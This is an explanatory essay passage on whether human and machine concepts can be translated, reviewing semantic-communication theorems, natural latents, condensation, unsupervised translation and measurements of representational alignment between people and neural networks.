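Most servers aren't trying to keep anyone out. Some printers expect files to begin with "%!PS-Adobe", which is hard to guess blindly but familiar to people who write printing software. Juba and Sudan (2011), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, use this example to argue that the cost depends on what each side considers natural. They describe the server's beliefs by a probability distribution Q over the user strategies it is meant to serve. The user has her own distribution, P, over the strategies that she thinks a typical server would serve. The agreement between the two is

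α(P, Q) = Σ min{P(ω), Q(ω)},

where the sum runs over all strategies ω. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all.

The user now draws candidates at random from P instead of working through a list, and checks them as before. If the server works efficiently with the users it is meant for, the time she needs is polynomial in 1/α. Suppose a server responds to any of 1,000 opening messages and Q gives them equal weight. P also gives equal weight to 1,000 openings, and 200 of them are on the server's list. Then α = 200 × 1/1,000 = 0.2, so each draw has a one-in-five chance of working and she needs five attempts on average. But if Q puts all its weight on a single 20-bit password and P is spread evenly over all 20-bit passwords, α is 1/1,048,576.

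The user needn't be sure what is natural. If she has two theories, she can give each half the weight, which slows her down only by a constant factor. Servers can also be designed for many kinds of user. Juba and Sudan describe one that serves exponentially many, each of which starts by naming the problem it wants solved. They compare this with the way a laptop identifies a device plugged into its USB port. However, these users all name their problems in one fixed code, so they share a small piece of language with the server.

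Speed seems to require some common ground. In *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, Juba and Vempala prove that if one user is efficient with every server in a class, and she can't tell those servers apart, there must be a common belief under which typical users would be efficient with all of them. They also show when learning can replace guessing. In the simplest goals, each round is a separate test in which the user receives a message, replies, and finds out whether the reply worked. Finding the right strategy is then the same problem as learning a rule from corrections, and a learning method that makes at most *m* mistakes gives a user who makes at most *m* + 1 errors. This is efficient for simple rules, such as comparing a weighted sum with a cut-off. For more complicated rules, a yes-or-no verdict contains too little information, so they recommend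 studying richer feedback.

Language models learn from human writing, so they already share many of their users' expectations about which messages are likely. As a result, people rarely have to search for a way to address these models, though checking what the models write is often harder.

### Compatible goals instead of similar solutions

If communication means coordination, the theorems contradict Bennett's claim that it requires similar solutions. They don't compare how the user and server work internally. Alice might evaluate Hex positions by a method that no person could follow, and Bob could still use her answers. She needn't have feelings or preferences like his either. *Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2008) states that the parties' goals must be "verifiable and compatible". Compatible goals can be very different, like those of a printer's owner and a company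 that only wants to sell ink.

Bennett could reply that some similarity remains. The user's list must contain a strategy that suits the server, and she must be able to compute the verdicts. If a server responded only to flashes of ultraviolet light, a person without an ultraviolet lamp would have no suitable strategy, much as Bennett's hearer can't attribute a goal outside her vocabulary. A computer can list every program as a possible strategy, but people can try only a few and may never think of the right one.

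The theory also assumes that the parties have already found each other. In Juba and Sudan's model, Alice and Bob take turns writing on a shared tape, and each knows when the other has finished. Juba and Sudan acknowledge that this assumption is questionable for messages between planets. One of Bennett's worries was that people would mistake a foreign intelligence's signals for noise, and the theorems don't address that.

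The standard for a good translation is also weaker here than usual. Goldreich and colleagues treat an interpreter as a function that converts the user's messages into the server's language, with an inverse that converts the replies back. The interpreter is good if the user achieves her goal with it. An interpreter that swaps "left" and "right" could be good for a goal that never depends on direction, even though it mistranslates both words. Goldreich and colleagues accept this because they identify the meaning of communication with the goal it achieves, a view they trace to John Dewey and Wittgenstein. Juba and Sudan were more cautious in 2007, writing that Bob's success should not be taken to mean that he "has learned Alice's language".

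Bob doesn't learn Alice's reasoning. In a game of Hex, he could ask her about the position after each possible move and choose one that leaves his opponent unable to force a win. He would win from any winning position without knowing why his moves were good. If Alice stopped answering, he would play no better than he did before she helped him.

### When nobody can check

People often want things they can't observe directly. Juba and Sudan distinguish *meta-goals*, which are wishes about the world, from *syntactic goals*, which concern only what the user can observe and compute. Roughly, they prove that a user can achieve a meta-goal without a common language if and only if achieving some verifiable goal is enough to achieve the meta-goal. The hospital's clerk wants the files to record each patient's sex correctly, and asking the patient is usually a good enough check. A good enough check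 is harder to find for a system that recommends treatments to help people live longer.

Survival can eventually be observed, and a user can still succeed in the long run with late feedback, but Goldreich and colleagues point out that the number of errors grows with the delay. If a treatment's results took ten years to appear, a clinic that tried one interpretation of the system's advice at a time could spend ten years on each wrong one. The theorems also assume that the user can recover from any error. That is reasonable for misprinted pages, but someone who tests her interpretation of the mushroom robot by eating what it leaves behind could die if she is wrong.

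A faulty check can be worse than a slow one. Suppose the user can't tell whether a machine's explanations are true, so she judges them by whether they convince her. Because the universal user keeps any strategy that continues to pass her check, she may settle permanently on one that gets her convincing but false explanations. Knowing that the machine is helpful doesn't allow her to relax the check. Goldreich and colleagues prove that if sensing detects failure reliably and within a bounded time for a sufficiently varied class of helpful servers, it does so for every server, including useless ones, with at most twice the chance of error. This is because a server can mislead everyone who sends short messages and still be helpful to someone who starts each message with a long string of zeros, so a check that works for all such servers has to withstand deception.

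Some goals are forgiving and need no sensing, because the right message only has to arrive at some point and wrong ones do no harm. A shipwrecked sailor can call for help in every language he knows without finding out which one the rescuers understood. Advice is rarely like this, because people can't follow every possible interpretation of it at once. Goldreich and colleagues prove that a universal user must have some form of sensing when there is only one chance to achieve the goal.

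Someone who has to act once on a machine's output and can't check the result therefore needs to know something about the machine beforehand. A reliable translation might be enough if people have tested it in similar situations. In a new situation, as when the hospital starts to photograph children, she may need the rationale.

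## Mathematical conditions for translating between systems of concepts

People can use a printer without knowing what its commands mean, but they can translate a machine's concepts only if they can express them with their own. Quine's rival translation manuals suggest that nothing guarantees this. Three recent theories give conditions under which two learners' concepts must correspond, at least roughly. Each depends on an assumption about what the learners already share.

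### Natural latents

A *latent variable*, or latent, is something a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when one learner's latents must be expressible in terms of another's. Suppose a person and a machine both predict two observations, X₁ and X₂. They give every combination of results the same probability, but they may explain the results with different latents. A latent Λ can satisfy two conditions:

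- *Mediation*: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ contains no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either observation is enough on its own to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Measuring any small region reveals the temperature, and once it is known, observing the molecules in one region gives almost no further information about those in a distant one.

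The theorem assumes that the person and the machine make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that satisfies mediation. The person can then be certain that her latent is a function of the machine's, whatever latent the machine uses, if and only if hers is natural. If her latent is a function of the machine's, anyone who knows the value of the machine's latent can work out the value of hers.

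The proof starts from mediation, which requires the machine's latent to contain any information that X₁ and X₂ share. If the person's latent satisfies redundancy, it consists of such shared information, so the machine's latent must determine it. For the converse, the machine could use either X₁ or X₂ as its latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. The person's latent is a function of the machine's in both cases only if she could work it out from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

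Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. A person draws a coin and flips it in two batches of ten. The person's latent is the kind of coin. Mediation holds exactly, because the two batches are independent given the kind. Redundancy holds almost exactly, because either batch alone nearly always reveals the kind. Uncertainty about the kind is one bit before any flips and averages about 0.0027 bits after either batch, nearly all of it from rare batches with four, five or six heads.

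Wentworth and Lorell also proved an approximate version of the theorem. If the machine's latent satisfies mediation exactly, the uncertainty it leaves about the person's latent is at most twice what remains after seeing either batch alone, or about 0.0054 bits. The machine may lack the concept of "kinds of coin" and describe the coins by where their weight lies, but its description must still reveal the kind. If each batch were a single flip, 0.47 bits would remain after seeing either one. The guarantee would then be almost worthless, because it would allow the machine's latent to leave up to 0.94 of the original one bit of uncertainty.

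The guarantee can also hold in only one direction. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, and the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Whether most of the first batch were heads is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The bias therefore determines this majority to within about 0.12 bits. But the majority doesn't determine the bias, since 510 heads and 990 heads are both majorities. A person who thought only in majorities could derive her concept from the machine's concept of bias, but she couldn't express the machine's concept in her own terms. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

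The theorem also doesn't help anyone find the translation. The machine could use an encrypted copy of the morning's flips as its latent. This would satisfy mediation and determine which kind of coin it was, but nobody could read the answer from it without the key. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two sides would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent.

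### Machines that predict better than people

The assumption of equal predictions applies only to the chosen observations, so the mushroom gatherer and the robot can satisfy it even though she can't see ultraviolet marks. Suppose two people each eat half of a mushroom, and both fall ill if it is poisonous and neither does otherwise. "Poisonous" is then a natural latent for the gatherer. The robot explains the same illnesses by the marks. If the gatherer and the robot agree on how often such pairs of people fall ill, the robot's concept must determine which mushrooms are poisonous. If the mark appears on all the poisonous mushrooms and no others, each concept determines the other. She can then translate "marked" as "poisonous" without an ultraviolet camera, though she still wouldn't know how the robot identifies the poisonous mushrooms.

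The theorem doesn't apply to the retinal programs. Their networks predicted patients' sex much better than the ophthalmologists could at first, so the two sides disagreed about how photographs relate to medical records. This is a serious limitation, since people often want a machine because it predicts something better than they do.

Wentworth's broader *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many different minds in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts. The theorem doesn't prove this, but Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation, so a system with little room to store or pass on information would tend to keep it. It is also the largest that satisfies redundancy, so a system that can't rely on any single input would tend to track it. They also cite empirical evidence that networks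 develop similar representations. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work in the field. One of their aims is to use a system's concepts to check whether it is safe.

### Condensation

A single natural latent covers one pair of observations, whereas people have whole systems of concepts, some more general than others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, deals with such systems. It starts from the problem that someone who wants one fact from an ordinary compressed file usually has to decompress all of it. Bennett feared that this kind of compression would hide a machine's rationale. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) compares compression to mashing information together and condensation to sorting it into droplets, so that answering a typical question requires only a few of them.

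In *Condensation*, Abram Demski (2025) explains the theory with an information desk. The clerks must be able to answer a fixed list of questions using a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it is relevant to. When a visitor asks one or more questions, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The goal is to minimize the total amount of text fetched, regardless of how much is stored. If questions about fluids and questions about animal populations both involve differential equations, it helps to put the equations in a separate notebook with both tags. Otherwise, the clerk would fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asked about both topics.

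*Elementary condensation* (2026) includes a small example. A fair coin flip sets the topic to animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random, from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. Each word contains two bits of information, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. The table shows how many bits a clerk must read under three ways of organising the notebooks.

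| Words asked about | Information in the answer | Each word on its own | Topic in a notebook for all three | Topic in a notebook for words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

No arrangement can cost less than the information in the answer. Eisenstat calls an arrangement *perfect* if it achieves this minimum for every combination of questions, as the one with a topic notebook for all three words does. (In the full theory, the cost of a notebook also takes into account what the clerk has learned from more general ones.)

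Eisenstat's main result is that two nearly perfect arrangements for the same questions must approximately correspond. The correspondence is between each notebook combined with the more general ones above it, so individual notebooks can differ. For example, one person's notebook for the first word might contain "cat", while another's contains "the first word on the list for this topic". Given the topic, either entry takes one bit. Combined with the more general notebooks, both identify the topic and the word.

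In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) describes how closely two arrangements should match when they are only nearly perfect. Leaving aside notebooks for single questions, if no two notebooks in either arrangement cover nearly the same questions, the notebooks should match one to one. Without this condition, a few notebooks from one arrangement together determine each notebook in the other. Eisenstat illustrates this looser match with a random walk. One person records the walker's position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another person divides the time at slightly different points. Their records don't match one to one, but a few of one person's records give a good estimate of any one of the other's. Similarly, in ordinary translation, a word with no exact equivalent may still have a short paraphrase.

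It is unclear how widely the theory applies. According to Demski, some sets of questions have no arrangement that is even close to perfect. The theory also does not account for the work the clerk must do after fetching the notebooks, so two arrangements could correspond in a way nobody could compute. Eisenstat's main example of an almost perfect arrangement involves biased dice, and he would like less artificial examples. He doubts that his current conditions fit ordinary visual scenes, where a tree and its branches are features of similar size.

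*Elementary condensation* applies the cost measure to concepts extracted from small language models and similar networks. One method achieved 86% of the possible saving on artificial data with known shared concepts, but no method saved more than about a tenth of a bit on random passages from the web. The questions about the web passages were about which word stood in each position, and the post suggests that questions about phrases or clauses might work better. The post did not test whether two good arrangements agree, so the central claim is still supported only by the mathematics.

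A machine that attends to unfamiliar features could satisfy the assumptions if it had to answer the same questions as people and organised its information almost as well as possible for answering them. A network trained only to predict sex from retinal photographs has one question to answer, while a doctor looking at the same photographs has many. Training also doesn't guarantee that a network will organise its information well. A network can sort knee X-rays by clinic because this improves its score, whether or not the concept of a clinic is useful for anything else.

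### Translation without parallel texts

Neither theory provides a way to find the correspondence. Translators usually learn from *parallel texts*, which have the same content in two languages, but nobody has these for whales. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked how much recorded communication would be enough to learn to translate without parallel texts.

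Their method relies on a *prior*, a probability distribution over English texts that measures how plausible each would be as a translation. A language model could supply one. GPT-3, for example, assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". The learner applies each of a set of possible translators to the recordings and keeps the one whose translations are most plausible overall. People write about things whales don't discuss, such as smartphones, so the prior has to cover what a whale might say and not just what people usually write.

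Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog", and four facts in English: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat small crustaceans. "Bwytaodd" appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and only sharks eat their own kind in the English facts, so "siarc" should mean "shark". "Eog" must then mean "salmon", and "bennog" must mean "herring".

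In the corresponding mathematical model, each text states a relation between two items, and a translator matches the *r* items of the unknown language with some of the *n* items in English. With probability at least 99%, the share of texts that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most a constant times

log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) · √(*r* log *n* / *m*),

where *m* is the number of recorded texts, *d* is the average number of relations per item, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two languages agree about which relations hold. More recordings reduce only the second term. The first falls as the language becomes richer or the agreement increases, and a language with four times as many relations per item needs only half as much agreement to keep this term the same.

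A richer language helps because it leaves fewer ways to be consistently wrong. Juba and Sudan's interpreter, who swaps "left" and "right", could go unnoticed in a conversation about turning. The swap would be easier to notice if the speakers also mentioned which hand most people write with and which side of the chest the heart is on, because each added fact is another chance for it to produce an implausible statement.

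A second model makes no assumption about how the unknown language is built. It assumes only that a random fraction α of possible texts is nonsense in both languages, like "I died 3 times tomorrow". The error is then at most a constant times

ln |Θ| / (α · min(*m*, |*T*|)),

where |Θ| is the number of candidate translators and |*T*| is the number of different texts in the unknown language. For instance, let α be 0.2 and suppose a translator gets 100 out of 1,000 different messages wrong. If each wrong translation has a one-in-five chance of being nonsense, the translator avoids producing any with probability 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion. Even with a million such candidates, the chance that any of them survives is no more than about 1 in 5,000. But if the language has only 50 messages and a translator gets five wrong, it survives with probability 0.8⁵, or about one in three, however many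 hours of recordings there are.

Simulations with artificial languages agreed with both results, but Goldwasser and colleagues don't claim that either model represents language realistically. The bounds also leave out the computing time needed to search the candidates.

The result requires a prior under which correct translations are plausible most of the time. That is reasonable when a machine's messages are about familiar things, but if the machine detects something new, the correct translations of its messages will sometimes look unlikely. "This eye is male because its vessels branch more" would have seemed odd to ophthalmologists before anyone confirmed it, and a translator that replaced it with a more familiar remark would have scored better. The method can tolerate some disagreement with the prior if the language is rich enough, but it is least reliable for the messages from which people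 would learn most. It is also of little use for an isolated signal like the hospital program's "pattern 12", because a wrong translation would conflict with almost nothing.

Some concepts may have no English equivalent. Goldwasser and colleagues define a correct translation as one that an imaginary mermaid fluent in both languages would give, and accept that she might have to translate a whale's remark as "something about echolocation". A translator could therefore be perfect by this standard and still leave out what Cappelen and Dever call alien content. Millions of fluent and consistent translations would be a good sign that a translator works, but Goldwasser and colleagues accept, like Juba and Sudan, that a faulty one could go unnoticed.

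### Whether concepts depend on purposes

In all three theories, the world could push different learners towards the same concepts. One objection draws on Wittgenstein's idea of *language games*, the activities in which words are used. *Wittgenstein's Language Games and the Critique of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023), a post that GPT-4 wrote as an experiment with feedback from Chris Leong, argues that these activities vary and change, so there is no fixed set of concepts for all minds to converge on. For example, a cook counts tomatoes as vegetables because of how they taste in a meal, while a botanist counts them as fruit because they contain seeds.

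The discussion below the post is more useful than the post. One commenter, apparently Wentworth, replied that the hypothesis concerns concepts rather than words, and that a word can refer to different natural concepts in different contexts. This resolves the "fruit" example, since the cook and the botanist can easily learn each other's use of the word. But another commenter answered that purposes also influence which concepts people form. Someone who never cooked might have no reason to group foods by taste.

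The theorists can accept this, because their results already allow concepts to depend on purposes. Condensation starts from a list of questions, and its theorem applies to people and machines that share that list. Natural latents likewise depend on which observations the two sides try to predict. Purposes may determine what someone asks, but the structure of the world limits how well any set of concepts can help answer it. These results require less than Bennett does, since the two sides need only some questions or predictions in common. But they guarantee nothing about concepts that serve only the machine's purposes, so Bennett's worry still applies to those.

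How much people and machines will have in common is then partly an empirical question. One participant in the same discussion argued that concepts depend on what is useful, but that everything exists in the same reality, and most things that last have to model whatever threatens their survival. This participant expected a weak version of the hypothesis to hold, with less agreement in unusual cases or under strong pressure to optimise. Another expected moral concepts not to converge, since the environment might not favour any one morality. The first participant added that the evidence so far is hard to interpret, because almost every system available for study has been shaped partly by human purposes. Networks trained on photographs people chose to take, with labels people chose, might agree with people for that reason alone.

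## Measurements of which features people and networks rely on

Networks that learn from photographs people took and labelled can still rely on features that people can't see. One sign of this is the *adversarial example*, an image changed so slightly that it looks the same to people, but a network now misclassifies it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the changes affect real features of the images, which predict the right label but which people can't perceive. Before this, researchers had mostly treated such errors as flaws in the networks.

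### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

In their terms, a feature is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. Suppose there are two classes, with *y* = +1 for cats and *y* = −1 for dogs. A feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the class, meaning the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is *robust* if it stays useful even when an opponent makes the most damaging small change to each image. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the class of ordinary images, and a change too small to see can reverse that prediction.

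A toy example (not theirs) shows how a feature can be both reliable and invisible. Suppose an image has 3,000 pixel values that vary randomly and independently, and each is on average a tenth of a standard deviation brighter in cat pictures than in dog pictures. A guess based on one value would be right only 52% of the time. A guess based on the average of all 3,000 would be right 99.7% of the time, because averaging cancels most of the random variation. Darkening every pixel of a cat picture by a tenth of a standard deviation would change the second guess to "dog" but hardly change how the picture looks.

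To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set as follows:

1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.
2. They chose a target class, say "cat".
3. They altered the pixels very slightly until an ordinary trained network classified the picture as a cat.
4. They added the picture to the new set with the label "cat".

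To a person, the pictures in the new set look wrongly labelled. The researchers trained a new network on this set, then tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment with a version of ImageNet, a larger collection.

| Training set | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on ImageNet version |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
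| Altered pictures, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

When the target is random, what people see in a picture has almost nothing to do with its label, so a network that learned only from visible features would be right about one time in ten on CIFAR-10. The last row is stronger evidence because if every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call ordinary dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the slight alterations. These can help with ordinary photographs only if ordinary cats have the same features, which the network finds without relying on what people can see.

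Networks of five designs learned from the altered pictures. The designs that did better on ordinary photographs after this training were also fooled more often, when trained normally, by adversarial examples made for the original network. Different networks therefore seem to find many of the same invisible features. This supports Bennett's suggestion that a machine's solution may depend on things outside people's vocabulary, and the evidence comes from a task that people set and can do themselves.

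Some adversarial examples have another cause. Ilyas and colleagues cite a case in which the alterations taught a new network nothing useful, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one network. It is also unclear how foreign the real features are to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, or are closely mixed with such things. If so, people could learn to notice some of them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter test of the features' usefulness, based on whether a network can learn good representations from them alone.

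Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on these features, no explanation of its decisions can be both meaningful to people and true to the network. They partly removed the problem by changing the training pictures to keep only the features used by a network that resists adversarial changes. Ordinary training on the changed pictures produced another fairly resistant network.

### Which objects go together

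People and networks also differ in how they organise what they see. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared the two with an odd-one-out task, in which someone sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. The human data were 4.7 million choices about pictures of 1,854 objects. The network was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. The researchers computed how similar its activity was for each pair of pictures and counted the picture outside the most similar pair as its choice.

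They derived a short list of *dimensions* from each set of choices. Every object gets a score of zero or more on each dimension, most scores are near zero, and together the scores predict which object is the odd one out. The human choices required 68 dimensions and the network's required 70. Some dimensions were easy to name, such as "food-related" or "round".

Similarities between objects, calculated from these dimensions, correlated at 0.55 between people and the network, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Raters who didn't know where each dimension came from judged that most human dimensions described what an object is or what it is for. Far more of the network's dimensions than of the human ones described how an object looks, or combined appearance with meaning. Four other networks showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from pictures paired with their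 descriptions.

Even the dimensions that seemed to match often differed. The network had an "animal" dimension, but some animals scored very low on it, while cages and mesh scored high, perhaps because they often appear in photographs of animals. Translating this dimension as "animal" would be accurate for most pictures but not for these exceptions.

Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most to each choice. In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network chose the same picture because of different dimensions. For example, a person might group two objects because both are tools, and a network because both are long and grey. Choosing the same odd one out is therefore weak evidence that people and the network share a rationale. The dimensions are also only a statistical summary of the choices, so they don't show how a brain or a network makes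 those choices.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a network's size and design had essentially no effect on how well it matched human similarity judgements. The training data and objective mattered much more. The networks represented food and animals in a fairly human way, but not royal or sports-related objects.

### Whether networks are becoming more alike

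Networks may still be converging with one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are approaching "a shared statistical model of reality". If the hypothesis is right, a machine's concepts depend more on the world than on the particular machine, which would make them easier to translate.

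Huh and colleagues compared networks by their *mutual nearest neighbours*. To compare an image network with a language model, they used the image network to encode pictures from Wikipedia and the language model to encode the captions. For each picture, they found the *k* other pictures with the closest encodings, did the same for its caption, and counted how many of the neighbours corresponded. The score is the average share of neighbours in common, from 0 to 1. The two networks' encodings don't need to be directly comparable, because the score depends only on which items are close together within each network.

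Among 78 image networks, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. Better language models also matched image networks more closely, although the language models had learned only from text. The highest score was only about 0.16, which means that, with 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours each, an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten were shared, compared with about 0.1 by chance (10/1,023 of ten). Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference.

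Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. Their mathematical argument assumes that pictures and text each preserve all the information about the world. Neither does, though in a preliminary test, more detailed captions did increase the match with the pictures. They accept that researchers may have steered AI towards human ways of representing things, and that a system with one narrow purpose might use shortcuts instead of a general model of reality.

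Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence comes from the measurements. There are two problems:

- Some measures compare the overall arrangement of all the items. Two unrelated representations get a higher score on these when each consists of more numbers, so larger networks look more alike.
- Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A network with 12 layers and one with 32 offer 384 chances for a lucky match, and deeper networks offer more.

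Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and to repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they find the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. If the real score is *s* and the maximum is 1, the corrected score is

max((*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

A real score of 0.40 with τ = 0.35, for example, shrinks to about 0.08.

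Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image networks and language models. It lowered the correlation between one common measure of overall arrangement and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable networks are thus more alike in which items they place close together, but there is little evidence that they are more alike in how far apart they place the items. Gröger and colleagues call this the "Aristotelian" hypothesis, after Aristotle's interest in relations, and regard it as a weaker form of the Platonic one.

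Other critics question what the networks are supposed to be converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on this, and that performance is linked to similarity only under the nearest-neighbour measure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations can't converge on reality as Huh and colleagues describe it, because they describe it as a probability distribution over events, and a distribution isn't a representation.

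If networks converged, they wouldn't necessarily become more like people either. The networks that learned from wrongly labelled pictures shared features that people couldn't see.

### Translating between embeddings without paired examples

A more practical test is to try translating one network's representations into another's. A text *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models may give the same sentence completely different numbers. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a translator, vec2vec, using a million embeddings from each of two models, with no passage encoded by both.

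They trained the translator to meet several requirements at once. First, a second network trained to detect translations should be unable to tell them from the target model's real embeddings. Second, an embedding translated into the target model's space and back should return to where it started. Third, passages that were close together before translation should still be close afterwards. In a test on one pair of models, the translator did no better than guessing when either the second or third requirement was dropped.

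The researchers compared each translation of new passages of the same kind with 8,192 real embeddings from the target model. The closest embedding belonged to the right passage in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. This is good evidence that the models organise ordinary text in similar ways, since the translator had little other information to use. Like the method for translating whale communication, the translator needs a lot of data. It found the right passage only 1% of the time with 10,000 embeddings from one of the models instead of a million, but 81% of the time with 50,000.

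The same results show how misleading a similarity score can be. Jha and colleagues also measured how closely each translation matched the direction of the correct embedding, where 1 is a perfect match. For one pair of models, vec2vec averaged 0.87 and found the right passage 95% of the time, while another method averaged 0.85 and almost never found it.

The translations also let people extract information from an unfamiliar model's embeddings. Jha and colleagues translated these embeddings into those of a familiar model, then used an existing method to turn the result into text. For some pairs of models, the text revealed information about as many as 80% of a sample of company emails, as judged by another language model.

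The main tests were easy cases, because the models had all learned from human writing and served much the same purpose. Translation became less reliable as the material or the training differed more. On medical records, the share of correct matches ranged from 1% to 100%. Between the text models and CLIP, it never exceeded 72%, and for some pairs it was close to zero. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about concepts that one model has but human writing lacks.

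### Training networks on human judgements

Researchers can also change a network to fit human judgements more closely. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) adjusted a "teacher" network's representation to fit people's odd-one-out choices, including how uncertain people were. They then used the teacher to label a large number of new triplets of images, far more than they could have collected from people. Finally, they trained other networks to reproduce these labels while keeping the networks' weights close to their original values.

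To test the result, the researchers collected new choices from 473 people. The largest change was for triplets of very different things, where people rely on broad categories such as "animal". The networks picked the same odd one out as most people in 36% to 57% of cases before the training and 66% to 69% afterwards, compared with 33% for guessing. A single person agreed with most others only 62% of the time, so the trained networks predicted the group's choice better than a typical member did. The networks also became uncertain about more of the triplets that people took a long time to decide.

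One of the networks had placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar textures or backgrounds. After the training, it placed them near other animals. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Google models that handle both text and images, did about as well as or slightly better than the better image networks had done before the training, so learning from language hadn't closed the gap.

Here the more human-like networks often performed better, although Bennett expected that people might have to impair a machine's thinking to make it interpretable. When the networks classified pictures after one example of each class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also rose on photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them. But these tests used categories that people had defined, so a human way of organising pictures was likely to help. It might not help a program that tells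 men's retinas from women's, a task doctors could not do at first. Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that human judgement has flaws a technical system shouldn't always copy.

### Why similar distances don't prove a shared concept

Two representations can get a perfect similarity score even if they encode different concepts. Suppose the mushroom gatherer represents red mushrooms as 1 and brown ones as 0, while the robot represents marked mushrooms as 1 and unmarked ones as 0. If all the red mushrooms in the test are marked and none of the brown ones are, the two representations will be identical on any measure. A high score is evidence of agreement about the items in the test, but weaker evidence of agreement about unusual ones.

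*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a network's "animal" dimension also responds to cages, it might represent animals and be wrong about cages, or it might represent "animal or cage" and be right about both. The paper argues that measures based on how representations vary together can't show which is correct, and suggests looking at the tasks a system uses its representations for.

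Two robots could represent every possible mushroom the same way and still follow different rules. Both might encode colour and marks with the same numbers, while one leaves red mushrooms and the other leaves marked ones.

A low score is also hard to interpret. If one robot multiplied its number for the mark by 100, different mushrooms would count as near neighbours, although the robot would have the same information as before. Image networks may be similar. In the 2022 study, reweighting and mixing a network's numbers to fit one set of human judgements also substantially improved its match with two other sets, so the network probably already contained much of the information people used.

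Changing a feature and observing the decision gives better evidence that the decision depends on it than comparing distances does. The slight alterations to the CIFAR-10 pictures changed the networks' answers, which shows that the networks relied on something the alterations affected, but not how they combined it with other features.

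## What reverse engineering shows about how networks solve tasks

To find out how a network combines its features, researchers trace the calculations inside the trained network and try to restate them as a procedure that a person could follow. This is called *mechanistic interpretability*. Arithmetic is a good place to start, because people know how they add numbers and can check whether a network uses the same method.

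### Addition by rotation

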